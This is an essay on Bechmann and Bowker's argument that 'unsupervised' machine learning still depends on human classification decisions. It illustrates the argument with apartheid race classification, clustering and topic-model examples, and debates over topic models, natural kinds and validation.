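# "Unsupervised by any other name": Bechmann and Bowker on human classification in machine learning

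## The article and the theory of classification behind it

*Unsupervised by any other name* is a 2019 article by Anja Bechmann and Geoffrey Bowker in the journal *Big Data & Society*. It is about machine learning, in which a program works out its own rules from data. It focuses on the kind that practitioners call unsupervised because nobody gives the program the right answers in advance. Bechmann and Bowker argue that people still do a lot of sorting in such work, mostly out of sight, and that this sorting can discriminate. This account is based on the article's published abstract.

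Bechmann is a professor of media studies at Aarhus University in Denmark. According to the university's profile page *Anja Bechmann*, she studies communication and collective behaviour on social media using large-scale data collection and machine learning, so she uses the tools that the article criticises. She has worked with Facebook data elsewhere, and she discloses that Facebook paid her expenses for several meetings. Bowker, an emeritus professor of informatics at the University of California, Irvine, studies information infrastructure, meaning the databases, forms and standards that other work relies on. The theory in the article goes back to a book he wrote in the 1990s with his partner, the sociologist Susan Leigh Star, who died in 2010.

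### Learning with and without labels

A spam filter is the standard example of supervised learning. People label each email in a collection "spam" or "not spam". The program finds features that tend to go with each label and uses them to classify new mail. The European Commission gives this example in its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) to explain which techniques fall under the EU's AI Act. Human judgement is easy to find here, because somebody had to decide whether an email such as a shop's newsletter was spam. Somebody else might have disagreed, and the filter reproduces whichever answer went into the training data.

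In unsupervised learning, the data have no labels. The Commission gives an example from drug discovery. A pharmaceutical company has descriptions of many chemical compounds, and a program groups similar ones without predefined groups, a procedure called clustering. The company can then look for untested compounds that resemble existing drugs and treat them as candidates for new treatments. The Commission also counts self-supervised learning as unsupervised. In self-supervised learning, the program makes its own labels from the data, as when a language model learns to predict the next word (strictly, the next "token") of a text that already contains it. By that definition, the first stage of training today's chatbots is also unsupervised.

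People can make decisions at every stage of a machine learning project that uses no labels. The term "unsupervised" makes this easy to miss, because in machine learning it means only that the data has no labels, while in ordinary English it means that nobody is overseeing the work. Labels are also where human judgement is most visible, so without them there seems to be nothing left for a person to decide.

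Two texts on the EU AI Act show the shift from one meaning to the other. The European Commission writes that an unsupervised system finds patterns "without explicit guidance on what the outcome should be", which excludes only guidance about the answer. Deloitte's *Defining AI under the EU AI Act* describes the system as generating output "without human guidance", which, taken literally, would also rule out a chemist choosing which compounds to include.

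"Autonomous" is a similarly broad term. The AI Act requires only "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement", and the Commission interprets this to include a system that needs a person to enter every input by hand, so long as nobody exactly specifies the output. The Act and the Commission's interpretation were published years after the article, so Bechmann and Bowker could not have been responding to them, but they suggest that the vocabulary is still in use.

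### Categories that people stop seeing

The article revives a theory that treats sorting as work somebody has to do. In *Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Star (1999) define a classification system as a set of boxes, metaphorical or literal, into which people put things so they can do some further job, such as keeping records or producing knowledge. An ideal system would sort by one consistent principle, never put an item in two boxes, and have a box for everything. None of the working systems they studied met these conditions, and they doubt that any could. Someone therefore has to settle the awkward cases, usually under practical constraints that have little to do with the things being sorted.

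Bowker and Star's best small example is the International Classification of Diseases, which governments use to record causes of death. Its original version had about 200 diseases because that was the most that would fit on the large census sheets of the time. A statistician using the list decades later would have had no reason to think about paper size. Bowker and Star call this naturalization. As people get used to a category, they forget the circumstances that shaped it and treat it as part of the world, and they notice a system less the easier it is to use.

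They write that "each standard and each category valorizes some point of view and silences another," but add that this is inescapable and not bad in itself, and they do not conclude that people should stop classifying. They worry that a choice buried in a form or a piece of software is very difficult to dispute, because anyone who objects to it first has to discover that it was a choice.

Classification tends to disadvantage people who fit none of the categories. Nearly every system puts them in a residual category, labelled "other", "none of the above" or "not elsewhere classified". Star (2010), in *Residual Categories*, cites the official list of occupations in Australia and New Zealand, which reserves codes ending in 99 for jobs with too few holders for their own entry. There were 77 of these categories in use, and Star points out that a purely numerical rule would put "prime minister"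 in one of them.

A residual category also groups cases that have nothing in common. A survey response coded "incoherent" might come from a person with Alzheimer's disease, a speaker of another language, or somebody who is tired of surveys. Sometimes the residual cases are the ones that matter most. In the early years of AIDS, one name for the disease was "gay-related immune deficiency", and Star recounts that patients who were not gay or not male, such as recipients of blood transfusions, were an unexplained remainder for several years.

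### A worked case: race classification in South Africa

Bowker and Star devote a chapter of the book to apartheid, under which racial categories had severe consequences. The Population Registration Act of 1950 required the South African state to assign everyone to a racial group. The four main groups were European, Asiatic, Coloured (the official term for people of mixed race) and "Native" or Bantu. A companion law made a person's group decide where he or she could live and work. Officials first sorted people by the boxes ticked on the 1951 census returns.

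The scheme required every person to belong to exactly one group, but the groups had no scientific definition. A legal scholar who reviewed the legislation in 1960 concluded that parliament was "attempting to define the indefinable". The boards that heard disputed cases relied on appearance and on "general acceptance and repute", which in practice meant whatever an official could think of to check. They examined people's profiles, felt their earlobes, called barbers to testify about hair, and asked whether a person ate porridge or slept on the floor. Many people recalled the "pencil test", in which the examiner pushed a pencil into someone's hair to see whether it stayed.

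About 100,000 people applied for reclassification, and few succeeded. Appeals took 14 months on average. During that time, a child whom the state had classified as Coloured could not go to a White school, and enrolling at a Coloured school might later count as evidence against the family's appeal. Some children took correspondence courses instead.

Sandra Laing grew up with White parents and attended a White boarding school until the age of ten, when the school expelled her for being Coloured. The law then allowed her to live with her family only as a registered servant. Her parents appealed as far as the Supreme Court, and after two years she was legally White again. The parents of White pupils still did not want her in the classroom. Later, estranged from her family and living with a Black man, she applied to be reclassified again so that the couple could live together legally. Bowker and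 Star call this "torque", the twisting of a life when a person's history and category pull in different directions.

They explain this partly by two ways of classifying that were used together. On paper, race depended on fixed criteria that a person either met or did not, but tram conductors and policemen judged people by their resemblance to a typical case. Laing was one race by her documents and another by her appearance, and whoever had power over her could use whichever classification suited them. People who did not clearly fit a category ended up in improvised spaces. Staff at one hospital put an unconscious patient in a side room by herself because they were unsure whether she belonged in the European or the Coloured ward.

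Bowker and Star call apartheid an extreme case, but they also say that it bears on any information system that attaches categories to people. That seems fair for a government database but is less obvious for clustering. The South African state forced people into four predefined categories, whereas a clustering program starts with data and produces categories from it. A reader could accept the whole account of apartheid and still think that clustering avoids the problem because it has no categories to impose.

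In the same book, Bowker and Star describe a closer case, a group of researchers at the University of Iowa who built a classification of nursing work from the bottom up. The group collected the things that nurses do, drew up a list of 336 interventions, and revised it through surveys, focus groups and trials on the wards. Although they started from practice, they still had to decide how finely to describe the work and whether making a patient laugh counts as an intervention. But they did their grouping by hand, so their experience is only a hint of what happens when a program does it.

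### The claims of the article

Bechmann and Bowker take up that question for machine learning. They begin by noting that people apply machine learning to very large collections of data to turn the data into knowledge. "The rhetoric", they write, is that the resulting predictions work well and are made with a high degree of autonomy and automation. In the article's abstract, they do not dispute that the predictions work well. A model may predict very well and still depend heavily on decisions that its users never hear about.

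Bechmann and Bowker respond to this rhetoric by demanding that researchers examine the process of applying machine learning in depth and identify where people produce knowledge in work that looks autonomous. "Knowledge production", a phrase from the sociology of science, covers the acts by which people settle what counts as a thing of a certain kind and which differences between things matter. One example is choosing to treat two Facebook posts as being about the same topic.

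Bechmann and Bowker propose using classification theory to find such acts. They speak of "reintroducing" it because it is much older than the current enthusiasm for machine learning. Their framework follows the steps of the work, from collecting the data to interpreting the output. This is useful because who sorted what, and by which rule, may differ from step to step within the same project. Asking whether a finished model was supervised only establishes whether the training data had labels.

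After arguing for what to study and how, Bechmann and Bowker turn to two experiments that applied machine learning to Facebook data from one author's lab. They say that they "demonstrate" ways in which classification and potential discrimination take place even in models that seem unsupervised and autonomous.

The two experiments can show that people sort and categorise in projects that would ordinarily pass as unsupervised. One clear example is enough to establish that the label does not guarantee the absence of human classification. The experiments cannot show how common this is across the field, or how far results in general would change if somebody had sorted differently. By using the word "potential", Bechmann and Bowker claim only that there is a route by which discrimination could enter, not that a model treated some group of people worse. Working on their own lab's data probably helped,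 because outsiders rarely see the small decisions in a project, but it also means that they had a hand in both the framework and the examples that illustrate it.

After the demonstration, Bechmann and Bowker recommend moving away from the concepts of non-supervision and autonomy altogether. They say this makes it possible to understand the "classificatory dispositifs" underneath. *Dispositif* is a term from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, and a classificatory dispositif is the whole arrangement of tools, rules and habits that does the sorting. In the hospital with the side room, it would include the law, the identity cards, the layout of the wards and the nurse's glance at the patient. In a machine learning project, it would include the algorithm and the people who prepare the data.

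The recommendation to give up the word "unsupervised" depends on a judgement as well as on the experiments: that the word's everyday sense misleads people badly enough to justify a new vocabulary. This judgement is more about readers and users than about models. An engineer could agree that people classify throughout an unsupervised project and still use the word, because in its technical sense it only ever meant that the data had no labels.

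Bechmann and Bowker's last claim is that analysis of this kind is "a first step towards governance of artificial intelligence". The reasoning resembles that of the 1999 book: a regulator, or a person disadvantaged by a category, can hardly contest a decision without knowing that somebody made it. The claim is modest and plausible. Finding the decision would not settle who ought to make it or by what standard.

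## The case that unsupervised models depend on human categories

The people who run an unsupervised analysis decide what data to collect, which records to remove, how many groups to ask for and what to call the groups afterwards. The program gets no labels, but each of these decisions can change the results.

### Five users of a social network

Suppose a researcher wants to know what kinds of users a social network has. She has data on five people, who post 1, 2, 9, 10 and 20 times a week. She uses k-means, a common clustering method, and tells the program how many clusters she wants. The program then looks for the division with the smallest sum of squared distances between each person's number of posts and the average for their cluster.

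With two clusters, the best division is {1, 2, 9, 10} and {20}. The first cluster averages 5.5, so the distances from the average are 4.5, 3.5, 3.5 and 4.5, and their squares add up to 65. The fifth user is alone in the second cluster and adds nothing to this total. The most obvious alternative, {1, 2} and {9, 10, 20}, has a worse total of 74.5. The researcher would report that the network has one very active user and four ordinary ones, although one of the four posts ten times as often as another.

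Now suppose she looks at the data first and decides that the fifth user is an outlier, perhaps a shop or a bot. She deletes the record and asks for two clusters again. She gets {1, 2} and {9, 10}, with a total of 1, and the network seems to consist of light users and regular users. If she had kept all five users and asked for three clusters, she would have found {1, 2}, {9, 10} and {20}, also with a total of 1.

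The totals don't determine how many clusters she should ask for. The best total never gets worse as she allows more clusters, and it reaches zero when each of the five people has their own. Statisticians have rules of thumb for stopping earlier, but she would have to choose one of those too.

The choice of scale also affects the clusters. On raw counts, the gap between 10 and 20 posts is ten times the gap between 1 and 2. If she thinks every doubling should be treated the same, she can take logarithms, which make the two gaps equal. The best two clusters for all five people are then {1, 2} and {9, 10, 20}, so the very active user is no longer a separate type.

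Some of these decisions are closer to classification than others. Deleting the fifth user is the clearest case, because the researcher has put a person in a category ("not a real user") that does not appear in the results. A form with an "other" box at least records how many people were put there. Choosing the number of clusters does not assign anyone to a category, but it determines how fine the distinctions will be, which was also a problem for the Iowa group that classified nursing work. The program returns only "cluster 1" and "cluster 2", so any descriptive names come from an analyst, and a company would probably treat the user in {20} differently if the analyst labeled that cluster "influencer" or "spammer".

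But 1 and 2 end up together in all four analyses, and so do 9 and 10. The researcher could split either pair by asking for more clusters or measuring something else, but she did not group them herself. The argument that unsupervised models depend on human categories is strongest when it allows for this, because it requires only that the results depend on people's decisions as well as on the data, and that the data do not settle those decisions.

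### How a topic model works

Researchers often use a topic model to find out what a large collection of texts is about. In *Probabilistic topic models*, Blei (2012) explains the simplest one, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which he helped develop.

In LDA, a topic is a list that gives every word in a fixed vocabulary a probability. A genetics topic gives "gene" and "dna" high probabilities and "jury" a very low one. All the documents share the same topics but mix them in different proportions. The model treats each document as if somebody had written it one word at a time, first drawing a topic at random according to the document's proportions and then drawing a word from that topic. With K topics, the probability of a word w in a document d is therefore

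P(w in d) = θ(d,1) × β(1,w) + … + θ(d,K) × β(K,w)

where θ(d,k) is the share of topic k in the document and β(k,w) is the probability of the word in that topic. Suppose an article is 70% genetics and 30% computing, and "data" has a probability of 0.001 in the genetics topic and 0.02 in the computing topic. Then the probability of "data" is 0.7 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.0067, or about one word in 150.

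Nobody writes this way, but a program can work backwards through the story. It starts with only the words and searches for the topics and proportions that would make those words likely. There are too many possibilities to check them all, so it finds an approximate answer. Words that tend to occur in the same documents usually get high probabilities in the same topic. Blei stresses that the algorithm has no information about genetics or any other subject, and that the topics "emerge" from the texts.

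His own examples also show how much people decide before and after that. He ran the program on 17,000 articles that editors had already selected for the journal *Science*. He set the number of topics at 100 for that collection and at 20 for a second one from the *Yale Law Journal*. When he explains the method using a sample article, he leaves out words such as "and", "but" and "if" because they give little information about its topic.

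The program did not name the topics either. Blei prints four from *Science* under the headings "Genetics", "Evolution", "Disease" and "Computers", which he puts in quotation marks. The top 15 words under "Disease" include "malaria" and "tuberculosis", but also "new" and "united". "Disease" is surely a sensible name, but somebody had to see what most of the words had in common and ignore the rest. That would be harder with a more mixed list.

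Better software can do some of this work. Blei describes a version that infers the number of topics from the collection, although its settings still affect how readily it adds a topic. Researchers can also compare models by how well they predict the words of documents held back for testing, but Blei sees no technical reason to suppose that a model that predicts better has topics that are easier to interpret. If the purpose is to help people understand a collection, somebody has to look at the topics and judge whether they help.

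### Cleaning the text

Before running a topic model, researchers usually clean the text. They delete stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of") and often reduce words to their stems, so that "vote" and "voting" count as the same word. Many also drop words that are very rare or appear in almost every document. According to *How Lexical Gold Standards Have Effects On The Usefulness Of Text Analysis* (2021), virtually every how-to guide for newcomers recommends removing stop words. A beginner who follows such a guide may not notice that this is a decision, much as Bowker and Star describe people no longer noticing categories that have become routine.

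Researchers have a good practical reason to remove stop words routinely. *S³* (2024) reports a test of many topic models on raw text from 20 Newsgroups, a standard collection of online discussions. Some models sometimes produced topics described entirely by stop words such as "the", "of" and "and", which made those topics useless. Several newer models rarely had this problem, so researchers may no longer need to make this particular decision.

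When researchers use a stop list, they sort the vocabulary into words that matter and words that do not, and the right division depends on their research question. Many standard lists include "he" and "she", so a historian who used one to study how newspapers wrote about men and women would delete much of the evidence.

*From Gentlemen to Frontiermen* (2026), a study of masculinity in English-language novels, is an example of careful practice. Its cleaning is "deliberately conservative", and it gives the model no list of masculine words. It keeps only words that occur in at least 25 documents and in no more than 65% of all documents. It uses a statistical rule to remove characters' names, and someone names the topics afterwards by reading their top words. These choices are reasonable, and the study states them so that readers can object, but a minimum of 20 documents or a maximum of 70% would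 have been reasonable too.

Denny and Spirling (2018), in *Text Preprocessing For Unsupervised Learning*, found that decisions about how to clean text have "profound effects on the results of real models for real data" in political science. They also argue that theories about politics are usually too vague to tell a researcher which words to keep. The choice would be much less of a concern if theory dictated it. As a remedy, they offer software that shows how sensitive the results are to different ways of cleaning.

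Other researchers have since gone further by repeating whole analyses under many defensible combinations of choices. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) calls this technique "multiverse analysis" and recommends it for computational social science. *IPMAN* (2026) describes a multiverse analysis by Balluff and colleagues, who tested claims from several published topic-model studies. They varied the type of model, the number of topics, the number of rounds of computation, the treatment of word endings, and whether to remove stop words and trim the vocabulary. They ran each of the 216 possible combinations three times and found that some of the published claims did not hold up.

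This is more direct evidence than any single example, but both types of model in the test let researchers supply keywords for topics in advance, so they are less purely unsupervised than LDA. Also, the three runs of each version differed only in their random seed, the arbitrary number that starts a program's random draws, and *IPMAN* reports that this alone explained a lot of the variation. Some of what looks like the researcher's influence is therefore due to chance.

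### Two studies of Facebook data

Bechmann had published two studies of Facebook data before the 2019 article appeared. They had their own research questions, but both show how people's decisions affect results when researchers evaluate or interpret a program's output.

In the first study, *Keeping It Real* (2017), Bechmann tested three image-recognition systems on 165 pictures from her own Facebook albums. She used her own pictures partly because Clarifai and Google Vision required her to upload them to a company's servers. The third system, Inception-v3, could run on a university computer. These systems were not examples of unsupervised learning; Inception-v3, for example, had learned from pictures that people had sorted into about 1,000 categories. But a user who submits a picture and gets back a list of words doesn't see that sorting.

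Clarifai's labels matched the human ones in 36% of cases, Google Vision's in 27% and Inception-v3's in 25%. The human labels came from Bechmann and a student assistant, who agreed with each other 96% of the time. They differed only on pictures of Bechmann's friends, whom the student did not know. This means the correct label depended on knowing something about the person who posted the picture.

Bechmann counted a system's label as a match if it meant the same thing as the human coders' label, even if the words differed. But she counted generic labels such as "people" or "indoor" only where they were meaningful descriptions of the picture, even though she accepted that they were technically true. Clarifai's 36% therefore leaves out some correct labels, and its score would have been higher if she had counted them.

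Bechmann also had to decide how many labels to consider. Clarifai automatically returned its 20 most likely labels for each picture, so she set Inception-v3 to return 20 as well, to make the two comparable. Google Vision returned 6.6 on average. Inception-v3 produced 667 different labels across the collection and Google Vision 481, but this difference partly reflects the limit of 20, which Clarifai, a startup, had chosen for its product. The effect on the match scores is harder to judge, because she compared the "most confident" labels without saying how many.

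Her main complaint was that the systems did not capture why people post pictures. Inception-v3 correctly recognised a book jacket, but she had posted the picture to show which book she was reading. She therefore proposed a second layer of labels for a picture's social value, such as "self as consumer" for food and "memories" for life events. Travel pictures were hard to label because some showed off what she had consumed and others preserved a memory. The new scheme had the same problem of overlapping categories as the older ones that Bowker and Star studied.

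The test was small, the systems are long out of date, and the owner of the pictures helped decide which answers were correct. The test is therefore weak evidence of how accurate image recognition is in general, but much better evidence that an accuracy score depends on who sets the standard.

In the second study, *Are We Exposed to the Same “News” in the News Feed?*, Bechmann and Nielbo (2018) looked for filter bubbles, in which personalised feeds supposedly cut people off from what others see. They analysed 14 days of Facebook news feeds from 1,000 Danes and defined news as anything the algorithm selected as relevant and showed to the user, which could include a friend's holiday pictures. They considered a user to be in a filter bubble if the content of the user's feed did not overlap with other people's.

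When Bechmann and Nielbo compared the sources of the links in users' feeds, fewer than 10% of users were in a bubble, but 27.8% were when they compared the meaning of the content. The media scholar Axel Bruns, who took notes when Bechmann presented the work at conferences, reports in *Analysing Filter Bubbles in the Facebook Newsfeed* (2017) that the comparison of meaning used LDA and related tools. It therefore involved the kinds of choices that come with a topic model.

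Bruns (2018), in *Filter Bubbles on Danish Facebook?*, notes that the two groups had only limited overlap. The measures therefore mostly picked out different people, and the two figures are not a low and a high estimate of the same thing. He also reports that the figure for links changed with the threshold. For example, a feed that shares 12% of its sources with other users' feeds is in a bubble if the cut-off is 15% and outside one if it is 10%. There is no accepted standard for the cut-off, and Bruns (2019), in *It's Not the Technology, Stupid*, found little agreement even on whether a bubble has to be completely closed.

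The people inside the "bubbles" may also have had little in common. In Bruns's account of the 2017 talk, most feeds formed one large shared space of meaning and the others were highly idiosyncratic. On that measure, "in a filter bubble" is rather like "other" on a form, a category for people who do not fit the majority. The people in it tended to be less sociable, with fewer friends, group memberships and page likes.

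To their credit, Bechmann and Nielbo tested different thresholds and discussed them in print. Their study shows that an answer can depend heavily on definitions even when researchers are open about it. But a newspaper that reported only "28% of Danes live in a filter bubble" would leave out the definitions.

### Is all learning supervised?

Some people within machine learning have also objected to the word "unsupervised". In April 2019, Odaibo, an eye doctor who founded an AI company, argued in *Is 'Unsupervised Learning' a Misconceived Term?* that all machine learning is supervised to some degree. Odaibo proposed replacing the distinction between supervised and unsupervised learning with one between internal and external supervision.

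Internal supervision comes from the data. Odaibo says that in k-means, the position of each data point acts as its label. External supervision connects the result to something outside the data. A program may put pictures of cats in one cluster, but nobody can use it to recognise a cat until somebody identifies the cluster as cats. He conjectures that no algorithm can learn beyond the scope of its supervision.

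Odaibo's point about external supervision supports Bechmann and Bowker, because people usually identify the clusters. The point about internal supervision doesn't help them much, because if data points count as supervisors, "supervised" applies to everything by definition and no longer implies that a person did anything. Odaibo's paper is short, contains no experiments, and is mainly of interest as a sign that the terminology bothered a practitioner in the same year as the article.

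Lao (2026), a computer scientist at Louisiana State University, develops the argument further for images. *Position* argues that models trained without labels can still be under human supervision. Lao begins with two Google image searches. A search for "tiger" mostly returns well-centred animals in standard poses, and in a search for "cup", many of the handles point to the right. The photographers chose what to frame and how, and a model that learns from such pictures learns from their choices. Two searches are only an illustration, but it is hard to doubt that people photograph things in characteristic ways.

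Lao also looks at DINO, a family of models that learn from pictures without labels. Their scores on a standard recognition test rose as developers added more pictures centred on a single object and fell when they added more generic ones. This suggests that the method works best when somebody has already singled out what is worth seeing. However, the test used ImageNet, which people had built around single objects and named categories, so models trained on similar pictures had an advantage, and the drop does not show that the models became worse at everything.

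Human judgement also enters through the learning task. In many of these methods, the program makes two altered versions of a picture, for example by cropping or flipping it, and learns to treat them as the same thing. An engineer decides which alterations are harmless. Flipping a picture of a cup doesn't change what it shows, but flipping a road sign can reverse its meaning.

These decisions can carry over from one project to another. Lao and several assistants checked by hand all 287 papers with "unsupervised" in the title at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, from 2020 to 2025. A growing share relied on an existing model from outside the paper, often one from a few model families, including DINO. A researcher can therefore credit a new method with discovering objects when the older model already tended to pick them out. The count measures reliance on other models, not human influence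 directly, but it suggests that a researcher can inherit choices without knowing about them.

Lao usefully limits the argument by not treating every assumption as a human category. Some methods learn from geometry or from the way separate objects move separately, and those regularities do not depend on how people take photographs. An engineer still chooses to use motion, but that is different from deciding which objects belong together.

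Lao accepts that learning without assumptions is impossible, but argues that this makes it more important to state them, because otherwise nobody can tell why a method works or where it will fail. This is a reply to the objection that pointing out human choices changes nothing, since every method involves them. The paper proposes a short checklist for authors to report, among other things, where their data came from, how they filtered it, and which existing models they used. Unlike Bechmann and Bowker, Lao would keep the accepted definition of "unsupervised", provided that authors say what their methods depend on.

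## The case that unsupervised learning limits the researcher's influence

A supporter of unsupervised methods can accept that people choose the data, the cleaning rules and the number of groups, and still think other methods give the researcher more influence. A sociologist who wants to know how newspapers wrote about public funding for the arts could read the articles and report her impressions, or she could draw up a list of categories and assign each article to one by hand, which social scientists call coding. With either method, her expectations could easily shape what she finds.

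Pääkkönen and Ylikoski (2020), in *Humanistic interpretation and machine learning*, compare topic models with both of these alternatives, starting from a dispute in cultural sociology. Richard Biernacki had tried to replicate three influential coding studies and concluded that the researchers had applied their categories unsystematically, in ways that confirmed their theories. He wanted sociologists to return to close reading. Monica Lee and John Levi Martin replied that "bad sociologists code, and good sociologists count". A coder interprets a text when assigning it to a category, and readers see only the category. A researcher who counts words interprets them later, so readers can look at the same counts and disagree with the interpretation.

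Counting also requires decisions, such as which words to leave out. Pääkkönen and Ylikoski accept this, and their defence of topic models is more limited than Lee and Martin's.

### What a topic model adds to reading

A researcher can run a topic model on a collection before reading any of it. She does not have to guess which words will matter, so the model can return a pattern she would never have looked for. The model also covers the whole collection, whereas a human reader may have made up their mind before reaching the last few hundred articles.

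One of Pääkkönen and Ylikoski's examples is a study of the Swedish discussion forum Flashback, in which Törnberg and Törnberg used keywords to select 12,796 posts about Islam or feminism. They fitted a model with 20 topics and found vocabulary from both subjects in 17 of them. Then they read the most representative posts and concluded that forum users brought up gender inequality to criticise Islam. They drew this conclusion from their reading and used the model only to choose which posts to read. Their choice of keywords also limited what they could discover, since it had already restricted the study to Islam and feminism.

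Pääkkönen and Ylikoski call this attitude topic instrumentalism. Topic realists go further and treat topics as measurements of something in the texts. DiMaggio and colleagues, for example, fitted 12 topics to 7,958 American news articles about arts funding from 1986 to 1997. They interpreted three topics as presenting arts funding as a conflict, and found that the share of words in those three rose sharply in 1988–1989. To check the measurement, they compared it with the dates of known controversies, so they had to know the history and decide how a "conflict" topic should behave.

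People therefore have to interpret the texts under either attitude. Pääkkönen and Ylikoski also argue that a model cannot settle a dispute between two experts who read the same texts differently, because the experts can disagree about the topics too.

### Objectivity as the absence of particular faults

Pääkkönen and Ylikoski still think topic models can make interpretation more objective. They follow the philosopher Ian Hacking, who held that to call something objective is to say that it lacks a particular vice. A reader might suspect a sociologist of picking quotations that suit her, or of relying too heavily on the texts she read first. Her work is more objective in this sense if she can give the reader good reasons to drop those suspicions.

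A topic model gives her some of these grounds. It ranks the documents by how much of each topic they contain, so she can commit to reading the top ten for every topic, and a critic can read the same ten. Anyone with the same texts, software and settings can reproduce the topics exactly. The critic may still reject her interpretation, but Pääkkönen and Ylikoski only ask for what the philosopher Heather Douglas calls interactive objectivity, in which researchers keep their procedures open to criticism that could change their conclusions.

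This is compatible with much of what Bechmann and Bowker say, since both pairs of authors find human judgement throughout the work. But Bechmann and Bowker worry that the word "unsupervised" hides that judgement, while Pääkkönen and Ylikoski argue that the method can expose more of it than close reading does. A topic modeller usually has to specify the number of topics, whereas a close reader often decides how finely to distinguish themes without noticing.

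The advantages depend on conditions that researchers often cannot meet. Researchers have to share their texts, which may belong to somebody else, and their critics have to understand the method. They also need to know the collection well before they can use topics as measurements, and the texts have to be fairly similar. Poetry is a bad fit because much of its language is figurative. Pääkkönen and Ylikoski also warn that computation can give an audience a false sense of objectivity. They say it is unclear whether researchers achieve the extra transparency in practice, so their argument is better evidence of what a careful study could achieve than of what a typical study does.

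### Can clustering find natural kinds?

A bolder defence would be that the groups exist independently of the researcher. Philosophers call a grouping a "natural kind" if it reflects the structure of nature rather than people's interests. Water, understood as H2O, is a standard example. If clustering algorithms could find natural kinds, the researcher's choices would matter less, because they would only affect how well she found groups that already existed.

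Mollema (2024) describes a recent dispute about this in *Responding to the Watson-Sterkenburg debate on clustering algorithms and natural kinds*. David Watson claimed that people learn to identify natural kinds through clustering algorithms or something very similar, possibly including processes in the brain. He did not claim that algorithms can identify every natural kind, and he allowed that different groupings could correctly answer different questions.

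Tom Sterkenburg objected that somebody has to tell the program how to measure the distance between two items before it can group them. If the measure suits the natural kinds in the data, the program may find them, but then whoever chose the measure has already done most of the work. In the example of the five social network users, switching from raw counts to logarithms moved the most active user into a different group.

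Sterkenburg also argued that clustering has no clear standard of success, and cited Jon Kleinberg's proof that no clustering method can meet three requirements that sound reasonable. First, multiplying all the distances between items by the same number should not change the clusters. Second, the method should be able to produce every possible grouping, given the right set of distances. Third, the clusters should stay the same if items in the same cluster move closer together and items in different clusters move further apart. A method that always returns two clusters, for instance, fails the second requirement.

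In Mollema's account, Watson (2023) answered in *Reply to Tom Sterkenburg’s Commentary* that choices such as the distance measure are part of the algorithm, since without them there is hardly an algorithm left. His restated claim was that clustering, or something like it, is essential to any effort to identify natural kinds. He also offered stability and generalisation as standards of success. The first part of this reply may rescue his claim, but it does little to show that clustering limits the researcher's influence, because the algorithm then includes a person's choice of distance measure.

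Mollema thinks Sterkenburg is too severe, because an imperfect method can still help scientists approximate natural kinds, and whether they have succeeded is an empirical question. But Mollema would limit Watson's claim to "kinds", without the word "natural". People use the word "water" for many fluids that contain much besides H2O, so the categories in ordinary thought and language need not match divisions in nature. This is a good reason to doubt that human thought arrives at natural kinds by clustering. It is a weaker objection to a chemist or doctor who uses clustering as one step in an investigation and tests the results by other means.

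HLRS's *Does clustering identify natural kinds?*, a short blog comment, proposes a plainer claim, that some clustering algorithms can construct some clusters. Somebody else then has to identify the clusters with natural kinds. The comment quotes Watson's own example of doing this, testing whether patients with different subtypes of a disease have different chances of survival. That seems to me an accurate description of good medical research, and the decisive evidence in it comes from outside the clustering.

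### Word lists and themes

Shadrova (2021) makes the most direct attack on topic models as evidence, arguing in *Topic models do not model topics* that a theme is not the same as a group of words that occur together. A literary scholar might say that the theme of "The King died and then the Queen died" is grief, a word the sentence does not contain, while a social scientist might say that the sentence is about royalty. The answer depends on what the reader knows and wants to find out, which a program that counts words cannot take into account.

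Shadrova thinks topic models therefore encourage apophenia, the tendency to see meaningful patterns in random material. Words an analyst ignores when she names a topic still count when the program estimates the topic's share of the collection. In Shadrova's example, a list with "journalist", "broadcast" and "radio" also includes "cat" and, a little further down, "food", "bed" and "dog". The analyst calls the topic "media", so her figure for media coverage includes some text about pets. Confirmation bias is also a risk, because she can keep changing the number of topics until the results look right to her.

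Shadrova cites a comparison by Gillings and Hardie, who interpreted 20 topics from their word lists and also by reading the news articles closely. The two interpretations matched for only one topic. Some of the mismatches were small, such as "wildlife" against "endangered or extinct wildlife", but a topic that looked like "community" from its word list was "terrorism" in the articles. This is strong evidence against naming topics without reading the texts, but weaker evidence against Pääkkönen and Ylikoski, who insist on reading them.

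Another of her examples is harder for them to answer. When researchers added ten texts to a collection of more than 3,000 decisions of the German Federal Constitutional Court, the topics changed massively. The most representative documents for each topic presumably changed too, so a rule such as "read the top ten" may be explicit but still rather arbitrary.

Shadrova also calculates that a researcher who considers five possible numbers of topics and 10,000 possible starting words has 50,000 potential models. Checking 50 of them would leave 99.9% unexamined. I would not put much weight on the exact figure, since LDA normally starts from a random assignment of all the words, and many of the models could be nearly identical. But researchers do usually look at only a few of the many possible models.

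Her criticism applies much more strongly to topic realism than to instrumentalism. She mentions with apparent approval a legal study that used a topic model only to find relevant vocabulary and then built its categories from knowledge of the law.

### What validation can settle

Even if researchers cannot avoid making choices, they can test how much the choices matter. Chang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Scientific Discovery*, recommend two kinds of check. To test stability, researchers repeat the analysis with different samples, settings and ways of preparing the data to see whether they get similar groups. To test generalisability, they split the data into two parts at the start and cluster each part separately. They then train a classifier on the clusters from the first part and see whether its predictions match the clusters in the second.

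A common measure of similarity between two groupings is the adjusted Rand index. It looks at every pair of items and asks whether the groupings agree on keeping the pair together or apart, and then corrects for chance:

ARI = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Identical groupings score 1, and random ones score about 0. The two groupings of the five social network users, one from raw counts and one from logarithms, agree on four of the ten pairs, or 0.4. Random groupings with the same group sizes would agree on 0.48 of the pairs on average, so the index is (0.4 − 0.48) / (1 − 0.48), or about −0.15. By this measure, the choice of scale matters a great deal.

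Chang and colleagues tried their workflow on 3,286 stars in the Milky Way, grouping them by chemical composition to look for stars with a common origin. They varied the clustering method, the number of clusters, the chemical elements included and the treatment of missing values. The most stable solution had two clusters, but these mostly separated younger, iron-rich stars from older, iron-poor ones, a division astronomers already knew. The researchers therefore turned to a solution with eight clusters, which was also fairly stable, and judged four of the eight robust enough to interpret.

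The checks limited what they could report, because they gave up half of their clusters. However, they preferred eight clusters to two because they wanted to find something new. They also acknowledge that these stars vary continuously in chemical composition. A program may cut a continuum in the same place every time, much as it might keep dividing adults into "tall" and "short" at about the same height. Stability is therefore poor evidence of a natural kind, though a stable grouping may still be useful.

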